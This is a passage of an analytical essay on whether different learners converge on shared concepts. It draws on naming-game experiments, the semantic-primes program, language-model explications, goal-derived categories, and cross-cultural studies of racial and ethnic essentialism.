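Separate groups can arrive at the same categories even when researchers have ruled out descent, contact and leading questions. *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations* (Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola, 2021) reports such a case among 1,480 Americans, all native English speakers, who played an online game in pairs or in groups of 6, 8, 24 or 50.

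The game used 1,500 unfamiliar shapes that changed gradually from one to the next, with no natural breaks. In each round, two members of a group saw the same three shapes. One knew which shape was the target and typed a label of up to six characters. The other used the label to try to pick the target, and both earned ten cents if the choice was right. Players never saw the same shape twice, so they could reuse a label only by applying it to a range of shapes. Each player played at least 100 rounds.

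Different pairs ended up with very different systems. On average, two pairs shared only 6% of the labels used by either, whereas two groups of 50 shared 50%. The groups of 50 also divided the range of shapes in similar places, while the pairs did not. Extra rounds entrenched the differences between pairs.

The researchers attribute this to how often people thought of each label. Players invented nearly 5,000 labels, but a few, such as "crab" and "bunny", occurred to many people independently. If one person in ten would think of "crab" for a certain shape, about four in five pairs would include no such person, but a group of 50 would include about five. The other players in the group would keep hearing "crab" from different partners and start to use it. They would rarely hear a label from several partners if it occurred to only one person in a hundred.

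To test whether groups adopted "crab" because it was the best description, the researchers planted players in six groups of 24. These players made up 37% of each group and used the rare label "sumo" for the shapes that others usually called crabs. All six groups adopted "sumo", and they resembled one another more than ordinary groups of 24 did, with an overlap of 58% compared with 35%.

The shapes alone cannot explain the convergence, because pairs saw the same shapes and diverged. The shapes must have contributed something, since some presumably look more like crabs than others, but they had no boundaries to discover. The researchers varied group size, so communication clearly mattered, but it only amplified a preference that players already had. Players thought of crabs and bunnies because they had similar eyes, knew similar animals and spoke the same language.

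If people had no common tendency to see crabs, large groups would have had nothing to amplify, so "It's Not in the Brain", the subtitle of the university's announcement of the study (Annenberg School for Communication's *Why Independent Cultures Think Alike When It Comes to Categories*), goes too far. The result does show that the tendency can be weak. Two societies could agree on a category that only a minority of their members would have come up with alone, and an anthropologist comparing them might mistake the agreement for evidence of a strong human instinct or an obvious feature of the world.

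The same could happen with artificial learners. If large, separate populations of AI systems with similar training each settled on terms by talking among themselves, the populations might agree closely on categories that reflect only a slight bias in that training.

Running the game with speakers of unrelated languages would help separate the effect of culture from other causes of agreement. If large groups of Himba and Americans each amplified their own most common label, increasing group size might make the two cultures more different, even as groups within each culture became more alike. If both cultures still divided the shapes in the same places, a common language and upbringing could not be the reason, but the eyes and brains that all human participants share still could be.

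## The proposed list of universal semantic primes

Verkerk and colleagues retested universals of grammar but not universals of meaning. Linguists in the Natural Semantic Metalanguage program, led by Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard, argue that people everywhere share about 65 simple concepts and build all their other concepts from them. These linguists call the 65 concepts semantic primes and claim that each one can be expressed in every language.

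Griffith University's *Chart of NSM Semantic Primes* (2017) lists the primes with the sentence patterns that each one allows. The primes include words for people and things (I, someone, something), quantities (one, two, all), time and place (before, inside), logic (not, if, because), evaluation (good, bad) and the mind (think, know, want, feel). A writer using them may say "someone feels something good" but not "feel good about something", because the second pattern is not thought to exist in every language.

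### How a meaning gets onto the list

A prime must pass two tests. First, it must be impossible to explain in simpler words without going in a circle. Someone who explains "because" by talking about reasons, for example, will soon need "because" to explain what a reason is. Second, every language must have a way to express it, whether by a word, a part of a word or a fixed phrase.

The idea goes back to the philosopher Leibniz, who hoped to find an "alphabet of human thoughts". In *“Semantic Primitives”, fifty years later*, Wierzbicka (2021) recounts that she proposed 14 primes in 1972 and added more as colleagues studied more languages. The list had 61 by 2006 and 65 by 2014, when she and Goddard announced that it was complete. They have since made one change, replacing "have" with "mine". She still defends 11 of the original 14.

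The two tests limit how freely researchers can add primes, even though the list has more than quadrupled. Each new prime makes definitions easier to write, but it also gives critics another meaning to look for in every language.

The test of indefinability seems the shakier of the two. The chart includes "die" but also allows the phrase "not living anymore", so one could try to define dying as something that happens to someone, after which this someone is not living anymore. Similarly, "after" looks much like "before" with the two events swapped. Defenders of the list would have to show what these paraphrases leave out. If they can't, the list is a little too long. That would matter less for convergence than if some languages could not express its members.

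### Paraphrasing a word in primes

An explication is a paraphrase of a word's meaning written in primes. Wierzbicka explicates "head" as one of the many parts of people's bodies. In her explication, when people think about their bodies, they can think of this part as round, big and above everything else, and as something they can move when they want. People can think because their bodies have this part. The word "round" is a semantic molecule, a meaning more complex than a prime. Writers may use a limited number of molecules when an explication would otherwise become too long.

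Explications can also distinguish expressions that a bilingual dictionary might treat as equivalent. Nash and Wilkins (2020), in *Where we part from NSM*, reproduce two explications by the linguist Nick Enfield, one for the English "you-know-what" and one for a Lao expression that literally means "that thing". People use both expressions in place of a name and expect the listener to know what they are thinking of. The English speaker doesn't want to say the word and knows there is no need to, while the Lao speaker doesn't know how to say it. A parent hiding a birthday present from a child in the room could ask, "Did you buy the you-know-what?" If Enfield is right, the Lao expression would suit someone trying to think of the name of a tool.

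The last paragraph explained that contrast in ordinary English. According to the program, the advantage of using primes is that a Lao speaker could translate both explications and check them without first learning any ideas peculiar to English. Enfield's version only partly achieves this, since it includes "have to", which is not on the list.

### Languages that seem to lack a prime

The linguist Daniel Everett reported that Pirahã, a language of the Brazilian Amazon, has no words for "before", "after", "one", "two" or "all", and none comparable to "think" or "want". Wierzbicka replied in *Understanding others requires shared concepts* that Everett reached this conclusion by refusing to accept that a single word can have several senses. Nicholas Evans argued that in Dalabon, an Australian language, one word covers both "know" and "think". *Semantic fieldwork and lexical universals* (Goddard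 and Wierzbicka 2014) disputes the claims about both languages. Other linguists have questioned whether Nepali and Igala, a language of Nigeria, can express "feel". Wierzbicka acknowledged in 2021 that the questions about Igala still needed a full answer.

Linguists can reasonably allow a word several senses. Even in English, on Wierzbicka's analysis, "part" expresses one prime in "part of the body" and another, "some", in "part of the meat was burnt". The danger is that a linguist who already expects to find a prime can pick a common word, notice that some sentences containing it translate well with that prime, and credit the word with an extra sense.

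A dispute about Warlpiri, another Australian language, shows how this can go wrong. In *Talking about our Bodies and their Parts in Warlpiri* (2018), Wierzbicka and Goddard argued that the word *yangka*, which roughly means "that one, you know the one", also means "part". They had found *yangka* in dictionary definitions of body parts, where the English translations of the definitions contained "part". One Warlpiri lexicographer, Paddy Patrick Jangala, wrote almost all of these definitions.

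Nash and Wilkins went through more than 1,500 of Jangala's definitions and found that *yangka* is part of his usual opening, which is roughly "X, that's that one which...". An opening with *yangka* begins 79% of his definitions of nouns and similar words and 98% of his definitions of verbs, but only 65% of his definitions of body parts. So *yangka* is, if anything, less typical of the definitions in which it is supposed to mean "part". It also occurs in his definitions of color words, and the English translations of those definitions contain "color". By the same reasoning, *yangka* should also mean "color", but Wierzbicka herself has argued that Warlpiri has no word for color.

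This seems to rule out *yangka* as the word for "part", but Warlpiri may still express the idea in another way. Jangala used a phrase meaning "that we all have" in 23 definitions, all of them for body parts. Wierzbicka's 2021 reply relies on the verb in that phrase, *mardarni* ("have"). She argues that a body cannot own its head, so a Warlpiri sentence in which a body "has" a head, arms, legs and many other things must be about parts. The Warlpiri dictionary supports her to some extent, because it gives the verb a separate sense for parts. Nash and Wilkins think the verb expresses possession in these sentences, as it does elsewhere, and that listeners infer that the things possessed are parts.

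Kenneth Hale, a linguist who sympathized with the program, raised a harder case from Miskitu, a language of Nicaragua. Speakers can describe the liver as "a thing of our body", but they can also call an intestinal worm "the thing of our stomach". Wierzbicka answers that a longer description excludes the worm: people's bodies are like this, they have many things, some are inside the body, and the liver is one of these things. I doubt that this is enough, because the description also fits food, which is inside every well-fed person's body but is not a part of it. Miskitu speakers surely know the difference between the liver and food, but they don't seem to learn it from that description.

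Hale thought that people share the basic concepts, though some languages lack words for some of them. Evans thinks that languages share a solid core of primes and differ in an outer set. The evidence on "part" fits Hale's view well, since nobody in the dispute denies that Warlpiri speakers can talk about parts of the body. A missing word is only a mild setback for convergence, because shared concepts matter more than shared words. It is a more serious problem for the program's method, because if people can have a concept without a word for it, linguists cannot complete the list by searching for words alone.

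The sample is also narrow. Linguists in the program report finding the primes in over 90 of the world's roughly six or seven thousand languages. Because some of those 90 are related or have been in contact, the number of independent cases is smaller still, although the sample includes many small and endangered languages.

### Language models as writers and examiners

Explications are also difficult to check, and writing one can take an expert weeks or months. No strict rules determine the result, so two experts could explicate the same word differently and have no agreed way to choose between the two versions. In *Towards Universal Semantics with Large Language Models*, Baartmans, Raffel and colleagues (2025) tried to automate both the writing and the checking.

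Researchers had language models write explications for 149 test words and scored each explication for legality and accuracy. The legality score rose with the share of its words that were primes and fell with the share that were other content words. The accuracy score measured how much the explication helped three other language models guess the test word when it was hidden in an ambiguous passage, with adjustments for unnecessary lines and missing implications. The researchers also fine-tuned two small models, called DeepNSM, on about 43,000 explications that had scored well.

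| Text | Words that are primes | Accuracy score (maximum 40) | Overall score (maximum 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary definitions | 8% | 12.1 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62% | 6.4 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 7.0 | 22.9 |
| DeepNSM, larger version | 64% | 7.3 | 24.6 |

The larger DeepNSM model had the best overall score, and in a blind ranking the two DeepNSM models together took first place 46% of the time, against 28% for GPT-4o. But ordinary dictionary definitions did much better on accuracy. Baartmans and colleagues put this down to poor use of primes and to circularity, meaning that a definition contains the word it defines. Circularity can't be the whole explanation. Only 10% of the dictionary definitions were circular, and even if all of those had scored the maximum of 40, the others would have averaged

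(12.14 − 0.1 × 40) / 0.9 ≈ 9.0

which is still above DeepNSM's 7.3. A dictionary can use near-synonyms, which are very helpful to a model trained on English and useless to someone who lacks those words. Still, these explications lost a good deal of meaning. GPT-4o's explication of "rough" would have suited "pointy" better. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are also old models by now, and current ones might write much better explications.

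The researchers then used Google Translate to put each text into one of five languages with few resources for machine translation, and back into English. Explications changed less than dictionary definitions. For Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda, the larger DeepNSM model's explications scored 55.6 on a standard measure of word overlap with the original, and the definitions scored 35.1. Plain wording probably explains some of this difference, because the smallest untrained model's texts still scored 45.0 though only 29% of their words were primes. A better control would be definitions written in short, common English words that are not primes.

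In *Faithful by Definition*, Xing and Cambria (2026) made explications testable in another way. They trained a model to turn a person's description of an event into a short script in primes, with twelve kinds of slot. Fixed rules, copied from published definitions of emotion words, then determined which emotion the script described. The system was right 33% of the time on a small test set, and 48% of the time when it could decline to answer. They report that a conventional model was not significantly more accurate. The low score may reflect badly written scripts as much as bad definitions, but the method at least uses published definitions to make predictions that can turn out wrong.

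### What a correct list would establish

If Wierzbicka and Goddard are right about all 65 primes, people would share the ingredients of their concepts, but not necessarily the concepts. Speakers of English and Spanish could share every prime and still place the boundary between bottles and jars differently. There are about 10^18 ways to string together ten primes, and though most are nonsense, the list alone does little to narrow down which combinations a community will find worth naming.

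A correct list would still guarantee that human concepts are intertranslatable, which is a form of convergence. Wierzbicka gives the example of the English word "fair", which German speakers borrowed because it expressed a concept that was new to them. She argues that they could learn it because it consists of simpler concepts they already had. Nobody could learn a prime this way, because a prime does not consist of simpler concepts.

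Many primes also differ in kind from the abstractions in Wentworth's hypothesis. The temperature of a gas summarizes something about the gas, whereas learners use "not" and "if" to combine other concepts, not to summarize anything in particular. If aliens had "not", this would tell us something about reasoning, but it would not show that the world divides naturally into categories such as trees and dogs.

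### Primes for things and primes for people

Whether a very different learner would have the primes depends on what each one presupposes. One can divide the list roughly in two:

- About 44 would be useful to almost anything that predicts the physical world. They include something, part, kind, the same, two, more, big, move, inside, before, because, if and not.
- About 21 presuppose a body, feelings or other minds. They include I, someone, body, good, bad, want, feel, think, know, see, hear, say, live and die.

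This division is an argument, not a finding, and several primes could belong on either side. "Can" appears in both "something can happen" and "someone can do something". "Above" and "below" are of little use to a learner drifting in space. A machine with a thermal camera might well notice when animals die, although the chart uses "die" only of someone. A learner also doesn't have to represent a useful idea separately. For example, a program might forecast the weather very well without a general concept of a part. Fu and colleagues' 13 dimensions, a rival candidate for a shared human core, are a similar mixture.

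If the division is roughly right, about two thirds of the primes could be world-driven. But a learner could build fewer everyday concepts from them than that suggests, because the primes for people also appear in explications of ordinary objects. For example, a head is explicated as something I can move when I want, and a chair as something someone can sit on. *NSM analyses of the semantics of physical qualities* (Goddard and Wierzbicka, 2007) explicates even "heavy" and "rough" in terms of touching a thing with part of the body and feeling something there. Wierzbicka's sketch for trees compares some of their parts to people's arms. A machine with no arms could certainly recognize trees by their trunks, roots and branches, so either its concept of a tree would differ from ours or the comparison isn't essential. I think the second is more likely.

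The main objection to the division is that, as with emotions, a learner that has to predict people will need the primes for people. A woman might try her front door, then a window, and then phone a neighbor who has a spare key. These actions have little in common physically, but they all make sense if she wants to get inside. A machine could work out her goal from any two of these actions and use it to predict the third. That is close to what Wentworth and Lorell require of a natural latent, so "want" may be a good summary of behavior even for a learner that has no wants itself.

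"Feel" is harder. The machine could learn something like valence by observing what people avoid. But if "feel something bad" just meant "be in a state that leads to avoidance", we would have defined it, and primes are supposed to be undefinable. So by the program's own standard, the machine would have a useful concept but not the human one.

Some evidence from language models suggests that the primes are useful for predicting human writing. *Semantic Primes as Explanans for Emotion in Large Language Models* (2026) reports recovering the primes from the internal activity of four models. In one of them, adjusting activity along a direction built from primes steered emotion about three times as strongly as using the best direction built from appraisals, which are a person's assessments of what an event means for them. Since all four models learned from human text, these results can't show that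 a learner would arrive at "want" or "feel" unaided.

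## Categories formed for a goal, such as foods to eat on a diet

People can combine concepts they already have into a new category when they need one. Someone escaping a burning house might carry out the children, the dog, the stereo and a blanket, which have little else in common. Barsalou (1983) gave this example in *Ad hoc categories* and called such categories ad hoc because people make them on the spot to achieve a goal. If the goal recurs, people may keep the category. Someone who has dieted for years, for example, hardly needs to work out at each meal which foods to eat on a diet. Psychologists call a lasting category like this goal-derived.

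These categories are awkward for the natural abstraction hypothesis because they cut across the way properties cluster in the world. An animal with feathers probably also flies and builds nests, but hardly anything else follows from a thing being worth saving from a fire. A dog and a stereo can both belong to that category, even though the dog has far more in common with a wolf than with the stereo.

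### Ways to escape the Mafia

Ordinary categories have better and worse members. For example, a chair is a better example of furniture than a bookcase. Barsalou tested whether this is also true of ad hoc categories, which are formed for a goal. Twelve students read short stories about people with goals, such as Roy, who has double-crossed the Mafia and can't stay in Las Vegas. They saw six options, ranging from a new identity in the mountains of South America to staying put. They circled those that were "ways to escape being killed by the Mafia" and ranked all six.

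The rankings agreed at .87 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Much of that came from the easy contrast between members and non-members, since agreement on the order of the clear members was only .54. Barsalou had also included eight doubtful cases, such as moving to Reno, and the students were almost evenly split over whether five of these cases belonged at all.

He then compared nine ad hoc categories with nine common ones, such as fruit and furniture, and ran further tests of memory and naming on partly different lists:

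| Measure | Common | Ad hoc |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between two people's typicality ratings | .50 | .56 |
| Different examples among 80 answers from 20 people | 20 | 37 |
| Words recalled from a list grouped by category | 58% | 42% |
| Ease of naming the category from four members (1 to 7) | 6.9 | 4.3 |

People agreed about typicality as much for ad hoc categories as for common ones, but they had more trouble thinking of members, remembering them and recognizing what united them. In a recall test, students remembered at least one item from an average of 7.33 of the 12 ad hoc categories, the same as for 12 random groups of words. So people can work out an ad hoc category with some precision when they need it, without having it ready in memory.

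The comparison is only partly about goals, because several of the nine ad hoc categories, including "things that can float" and "things that have a smell", name a property and not a goal. People may agree that a skunk is a good example of something with a smell simply because they all know that skunks smell.

The naming task is more informative about goals. Students saw four items, such as moving to the remote reaches of Wyoming, sailing around the world, going to Mexico and becoming a drunk in Detroit, and tried to name a category that included them all. Without a story, 12 students gave an average of nearly six different categories per set, compared with slightly more than two when a story described someone's goal. Knowing the goal mostly determined which category they chose. The students had no established word to copy, so this is a small case of convergence, although they shared a cultural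 background that included much the same gangster films.

### Ideals and averages

In 1983 Barsalou explained the rankings by how similar each item is to the concept of the category. He later distinguished similarity to the other members, which psychologists call central tendency, from similarity to an ideal, meaning whatever would serve the goal best. According to *Tall is typical* (Lynch, Coley and Medin, 2000), he found in 1985 that central tendency was the main influence on typicality in ordinary categories but played no part in goal-derived ones. A down jacket is the best example of clothes to wear in the snow because it is the warmest, regardless of how much it resembles a scarf or a pair of boots.

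An ideal can lie at the edge of a category or outside it. For foods to eat on a diet, the ideal might be zero fat, but few satisfying foods are fat-free. A learner that found categories by clustering and took the middle of each cluster as the best example would therefore get goal-based categories badly wrong, however good its data.

Lynch and colleagues suspected that goals also shape ordinary categories, and they tested this with "tree". They asked 20 students and 24 tree specialists from the Chicago area to rate 48 local species on how good an example of a tree each was. Resemblance to other trees did not explain either group's ratings. The students gave higher ratings to familiar species. The specialists preferred tall species and gave lower ratings to "weed trees", which grow fast, have weak wood and need a lot of attention. They ranked white oak, sugar maple and bur oak highest, and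 the two shortest species, gray dogwood and American elder, lowest. The students ranked the Amur maple first, perhaps because they knew the word "maple", while the specialists ranked it third from last.

Weediness clearly depends on goals, since a tree is a weed only to someone who wants a tidy park. It is less clear that height does. The researchers thought of height after looking at the results, and nobody's job is simply to have tall trees. Height may be what separates trees from shrubs, which would put the tallest species furthest from the boundary. If so, a learner with no interest in parks could also come to see tall trees as the best examples.

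The influence of goals is clearer in a study of how people judge birds, which Lynch and colleagues describe. The anthropologist Scott Atran showed pictures of 104 Central American birds to Michigan students and to Itzaj Maya, who farm and hunt in the rainforest of northern Guatemala. Both groups sorted the birds in ways that made small perching birds, such as sparrows, the most similar to birds in general. The students also considered these the "truest" birds, but the Itzaj chose the wild turkey for its beauty and tasty meat. As with the household containers, people agreed about which things were alike but disagreed about something else, here which bird best represents the category.

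### Breakfast foods and dairy products

People can also keep more than one grouping of the same things. In seven studies, Ross and Murphy (1999, *Food for thought*) found that people categorize food both by kind, such as vegetables and meats, and by occasion, such as breakfast foods and snacks. Foinant (2024) gives birthday foods as another example. When people sorted foods into piles, they relied mainly on kind, but also on occasion to some extent. Kinds came to mind most readily, followed by occasions, then ad hoc categories that people had never used before. This order is roughly what one would expect if repeated use establishes a category.

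In two of the studies, people used both groupings to infer a wide range of properties, but each grouping was better for some properties than for others. Steak, for instance, is rich in iron because it is meat, and people often drink wine with it because it is a dinner food. Someone planning meals for a family trip would want both groupings, one to balance the diet and the other to make sure there is something for breakfast.

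An outsider could not discover both groupings equally easily. A machine that analyzed the chemistry of foods would probably group meats together, and perhaps dairy products. It would have no reason to group eggs with cereal and orange juice unless it watched people eat, and then it would be learning a local custom. A machine with only the groupings based on chemistry would not be wrong, but it could not predict what a hotel serves for breakfast.

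### What tree specialists do all day

If goals shape categories, people who work with the same things for different reasons should group them differently. Medin, Lynch, Coley and Atran tested this in 1997 with three kinds of tree specialist from the Chicago area, and Lynch and colleagues later summarized the results. Taxonomists mainly did research and teaching, landscapers chose trees to suit a setting, and maintenance workers planted, pruned and removed trees in parks and along streets. Each specialist sorted cards naming 48 tree species into groups that "go together by nature", then merged the groups into larger ones and split them into smaller ones, explaining each step.

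Most groupings followed botanical kinds or the form of the trees. Landscapers made the most goal-based groupings, such as street trees, shade trees and ornamental trees. Maintenance workers often made a group of weed trees, and taxonomists made no goal-based groups. But classifying plants by kind is a taxonomist's work, so the taxonomists' sorting may reflect their goals as much as the landscapers' sorting does.

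The instruction probably encouraged agreement too. In pretests in Guatemala, the same researchers had asked Itzaj Maya to sort animals by similarity, and got conflicting answers based on how people use the animals. Some people put horses with cows because tapirs don't carry loads, and others put tapirs with cows because nobody eats horses at festivals. The Itzaj produced orderly groups of related animals only when the researchers asked which ones went together "by nature". They evidently could sort either way, and the wording of the question determined which way they did.

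The specialists differed much more in what they inferred from the groups. Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996), in *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, told them about two new tree diseases, one affecting white pine and weeping willow and the other affecting two species of birch, and asked which was likely to affect more other kinds of tree. A pine and a willow are very different, so a disease that attacks both might well attack nearly any tree. Over a series of such problems, taxonomists chose the more varied pair 86% of the time and landscapers 71%. Maintenance workers chose it only 27% of the time, clearly below chance.

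Almost all the maintenance workers chose the birches, and they had good reasons. They often pointed out that birches catch diseases easily and that cities plant many of them, which gives a disease many chances to spread. How a disease spreads matters to these workers because they have to cut down the dead trees. The Itzaj reasoned similarly about mammals. They chose the more varied pair 35% of the time, compared with 96% for Michigan students, and explained their answers by which animals live close together. They did understand the value of varied evidence, since they preferred to check a purchase of corn by looking at cobs from two bags instead of one.

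Differences in their work may not fully explain the result, because the maintenance workers generally had less formal education than the other specialists. The result matters for convergence whatever its cause, because people also use concepts to make inferences. For example, a taxonomist and a park worker could agree on which trees in Chicago are birches but expect different trees to fall ill next.

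### One learner that eats and one that burns

A simple calculation shows when different goals should produce different categories. Suppose one learner needs food, another needs fuel, and each can divide objects into only two categories. The first divides them by whether they are edible, and the second by whether they burn well. Suppose also that half of all objects are edible and half burn well.

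How far the two groupings agree depends on *m*, the share of objects for which the two properties match, so that an object either has both or has neither. The information that the groupings share, which is how much knowing one learner's category for an object reduces uncertainty about the other's, is

1 + m log₂ m + (1 − m) log₂(1 − m) bits

If the properties are unrelated, they match in half of all objects by chance, and the formula gives zero. Knowing that something is edible then doesn't help a learner guess whether it burns. If the properties match in 90% of objects, the groupings share about 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. The learners and their needs are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the objects.

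The result is also 0.53 if the properties match in just 10% of objects. Almost nothing edible then burns, and almost everything inedible does. The two learners have opposite goals, but they divide the objects in almost the same way, so either could easily learn to use the other's categories.

### Learners with several goals

A defender of natural abstractions can accept all this and reply that goals only determine which properties a learner attends to. The properties themselves don't depend on the goal, since down is warm whether or not anyone wants a jacket. The defender can also argue that a learner with one goal may need only one property, but a learner with many goals would need a great many separate categories unless it used whatever structure the properties share.

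To test this reply, we can extend the example by supposing that edibility, burning and other useful properties tend to match because they all depend on an underlying kind, such as whether a thing comes from a plant. Each property matches the kind in 94.7% of objects, and the exceptions are independent, so any two properties match in 90%, as before. Each learner now has three goals, none shared with the other learner, but still only two categories. If each learner classifies objects by the majority of its own three properties, it identifies the underlying kind correctly 99.2% of the time, and the two learners share about 0.88 bits instead of 0.53.

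This supports the reply, but only under two conditions. First, there has to be an underlying kind, because if all six properties were unrelated, the learners would share nothing however many goals they had. Second, the learners must have limited capacity. A learner that relies on the majority misjudges each of its three properties in about 5% of objects. If it could keep three separate groupings, it would avoid these mistakes and have little reason to use the kind. People seem to have enough capacity for several groupings, at least for food.

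Some of the human evidence fits the reply well. Even specialists with practical jobs mostly sorted trees by kind. Coley and colleagues asked Itzaj Maya and American students how confidently they would extend a new property from some members of a category to all of them. Both groups were confident up to the level of categories like "trout" and "oak", but much less confident for "fish" and "tree". The Itzaj live off the forest and the students knew little about it, so a shared practical goal can hardly explain why both favored the same level.

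Coley and colleagues had not expected this from the students, who in earlier research knew far more about trees in general than about oaks. The researchers suggest that the students were guided by language. English has a separate word for oaks but gives the various kinds compound names such as "red oak" and "white oak", which may be enough to signal that oaks are the group with the most in common. If so, the students were relying on distinctions that earlier English speakers had drawn from experience, and their judgments are not independent evidence that oaks are a natural group.

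The reply predicts that learners with a single narrow task should converge on human concepts least reliably. The easily fooled image classifiers in Kulveit's 2026 essay fit this prediction, since their training rewards them only for labeling pictures correctly. Requiring consistent answers at several resolutions brought classifiers closer to human vision, as the reply would suggest. However, this requirement constrained how they processed pictures and did not give them a second goal, so the result doesn't show that more goals would have had the same effect.

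The food and fuel learners suggest why a narrow classifier can look so human until someone tries to fool it. They agree on 90% of objects, so someone who tested them on random objects might conclude that they had nearly the same concept. But a tester could also choose objects only from the other 10%, and the learners would disagree on every one.

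## Racial and ethnic categories in Brazil, Mongolia and Madagascar

Someone who counts as black in the United States may count as brown or white in Brazil. Americans have long classified people mainly by ancestry. Under the one-drop rule, which several southern states wrote into law in the early twentieth century, anyone with a known African ancestor, however distant, was classified as black. Virginia's Racial Integrity Act of 1924 classified people as white only if they had no trace of other ancestry, apart from a small allowance for American Indian ancestry.

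Brazilians rely more than Americans do on skin color, hair and facial features when they classify people by race. In 1970 the anthropologist Marvin Harris reported that 100 Brazilians used 492 different terms for the people in 72 drawings. That number overstates how finely Brazilians divide people in practice, since a few words cover most of the population and the census offers only five categories. A better sign of the difference is that Brazilians may place full siblings in different categories if one is darker than the other. This is impossible under the American one-drop rule, which counts anyone with a black ancestor as black, because full siblings have the same ancestors. Brazilians and Americans can see the same range of skin colors, so they disagree about what makes people black, not only about what to call them.

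### What genes can and cannot settle

Human genetic variation mostly changes gradually with distance. In 1972 the geneticist Richard Lewontin estimated that about 85% of it lies within local populations. Geneticists can still often tell roughly where a person's ancestors lived, because many small differences add up. Suppose that at each of 100 independent places in the genome, 60% of one population and 40% of another have a certain variant. Guessing a person's population from one place would be wrong 40% of the time, but going by the majority of all 100 would be wrong only about 2% of the time, even though just 4% of the variation at each place lies between the populations.

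*Ancestry inferences from DNA testing results* (Kampourakis and Fux, 2025) describes 12 genetic markers that sorted a large sample perfectly into Africans, Europeans, East Asians and South Asians. This worked only because the geneticists had left out people from Mexico, Puerto Rico, Colombia and Peru, many of whom have ancestors from several continents, as many Brazilians do. The groups also depend on which markers are used. At one of the 12, the same variant makes up 93% of copies in Africa and 99% in East Asia but only 0.3% in Europe, so sorting by that marker alone would put Africans with East Asians.

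Broad ancestry is therefore fairly world-driven. A machine given only genomes could recover it from either half of the genome alone. But it would have no reason to draw the line where Virginia did. A woman with one African great-great-grandparent and 15 European ones has, on average, about 94% European ancestry. The machine would place her near Europeans, while a Virginian official who knew her family tree would have classed her with people whose ancestors were all African. Cartmill, in *The Status of the Race Concept in Physical Anthropology*, accepts that some hereditary differences follow geography but denies that this supports racial classifications.

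### Switched at birth

Many people nevertheless believe that racial and ethnic groups differ by nature. Psychologists call this psychological essentialism, the tendency to treat members of a category as sharing a hidden nature that makes them what they are. Gelman (2025) stresses in *Childhood Essentialism* that this is a claim about what people believe, not about what exists. People need not know what the hidden nature is to assume that it exists and causes the features they can see.

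The standard test separates birth from upbringing. A researcher might describe a newborn rabbit that grows up with monkeys and never sees another rabbit, then ask whether it will prefer carrots or bananas. Children usually say carrots by the age of four or five. Sousa and colleagues, whose work Kampourakis and Fux summarize, told people in a Brazilian community about a calf that grew up with pigs. Adults and children aged four to seven expected it to moo and have a straight tail, and they gave similar answers about traits the researchers had made up, such as the shape of its heart during sleep.

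The researchers then said that a doctor had replaced all the calf's blood with blood from the pig. Adults still said the calf would grow up to be a cow, but most children now said it would be a pig. Children in this community often hear adults explain family ties by shared blood, and they may have taken this literally. In a similar study in the United States, Menominee children were more likely than their neighbors of European descent to think that new blood would change an animal's kind. The Menominee, a Native American people, decide tribal membership by the proportion of a person's documented ancestors who were full-blood Native Americans. Children in all these places expected a hidden cause, but what they heard from adults influenced what they thought it was.

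Answers about human babies need more careful interpretation. Someone who expects an adopted boy to grow as tall as his birth father is right about heredity, but does not necessarily believe in racial or ethnic natures. Adults in many places expect a child to get bodily traits from the birth parents and beliefs from the parents who raise the child, which psychologists call the differentiated pattern. According to Moya et al. (2015), this pattern appears by middle childhood in the United States, by adolescence in India and only by adulthood in Madagascar. The evidence from Madagascar includes *Zafimaniry*, in which Bloch, Solomon and Carey (2001) questioned adults and children aged 7 to 16 in a remote village. People there profess quite different ideas about what fixes a person's traits, but the adults' answers converged with those of Americans, though the pattern developed more slowly.

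### Mongols and Kazakhs

In *Are Ethnic Groups Biological “Species” to the Human Brain?*, Gil-White (2001) asked the adoption question of the Torguuds, Mongol herders who share a district of western Mongolia with Kazakhs. The two groups herd the same animals, and neither ranks above the other. They also look much alike, so differences in appearance are unlikely to explain any belief that they have different natures.

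In 1997 Gil-White told 59 Torguuds a story in which a Kazakh couple gives a baby to a Mongol couple. The child learns Mongol customs and language, never meets a Kazakh and never hears about the adoption. Gil-White asked them what the child's ethnicity was. In 1998 he asked another 41 Torguuds about a Mongol baby raised by Kazakhs. Most judged ethnicity by descent. They did so more often in 1998, when he asked his questions in random order, than in 1997, when he deliberately used an order that hinted that upbringing should matter.

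People who classify a child's ethnicity by descent may only be following a rule for using a word. A baby born abroad to American parents is usually an American citizen, but people don't conclude from this that she will like baseball. The Mongolian word for ethnicity, *ündesten*, comes from the word for "root", so people may have thought that Gil-White was asking about descent. He recognized this problem and asked 23 of those who had classified the child by descent how the Mongol child would behave. Seventeen expected her to behave somewhat like a Mongol, though she had never met one. This expectation is much closer to a belief in a hidden nature, but Gil-White had chosen the 23 from the people most likely to hold that belief.

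Some people seemed to hold the belief without knowing it. Tsoloo, a 21-year-old Torguud guide, insisted that upbringing alone determined a person's ethnicity. He also believed that the Uryankhai, a neighboring people, could cast curses. When Gil-White asked about an Uryankhai baby raised by Torguuds, Tsoloo said that the child would have this power and never know it. Siddiqui (2023) found a similar pattern in a larger group, where adults gave more essentialist answers about nationality under time pressure. People who have time to think may reject an intuition that still guides their other judgments.

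Other Mongolians disagreed. At a party, a group of old Kazakh men told Gil-White that a Mongol girl who grew up as a Kazakh would be a Kazakh. Younger men protested that she would be "different inside". Kazakhs in general were more willing than Torguuds to judge ethnicity by upbringing, provided the child became a Muslim.

Gil-White also asked 14 Torguuds about a baby born into one Torguud clan and raised by another. Clan membership also passes by descent, but once they understood the question, all 14 said the child would be exactly like the clan that raised her. He suggests that people attribute hidden natures to groups with a rule against intermarriage, and most Torguuds would let their children marry any Mongol but not a Kazakh. However, when Gil-White asked other members of the child's birth clan how the clans' customs differed, they called the differences very minor and could name hardly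 any beyond speech. This weakens the comparison, because if the clans barely differ, the child has few traits of her birth clan to keep.

### The Vezo

*Constraints on conceptual development* (Astuti, Solomon and Carey, 2004) reports four studies of the Vezo, who live by fishing on the coast of Madagascar. Anthropologists had described Vezo ideas about kinship and identity as radically different from those of North Americans, so studying the Vezo was a demanding test for any claim about universal concepts. The studies covered adults, children and adolescents, as well as beliefs about animals.

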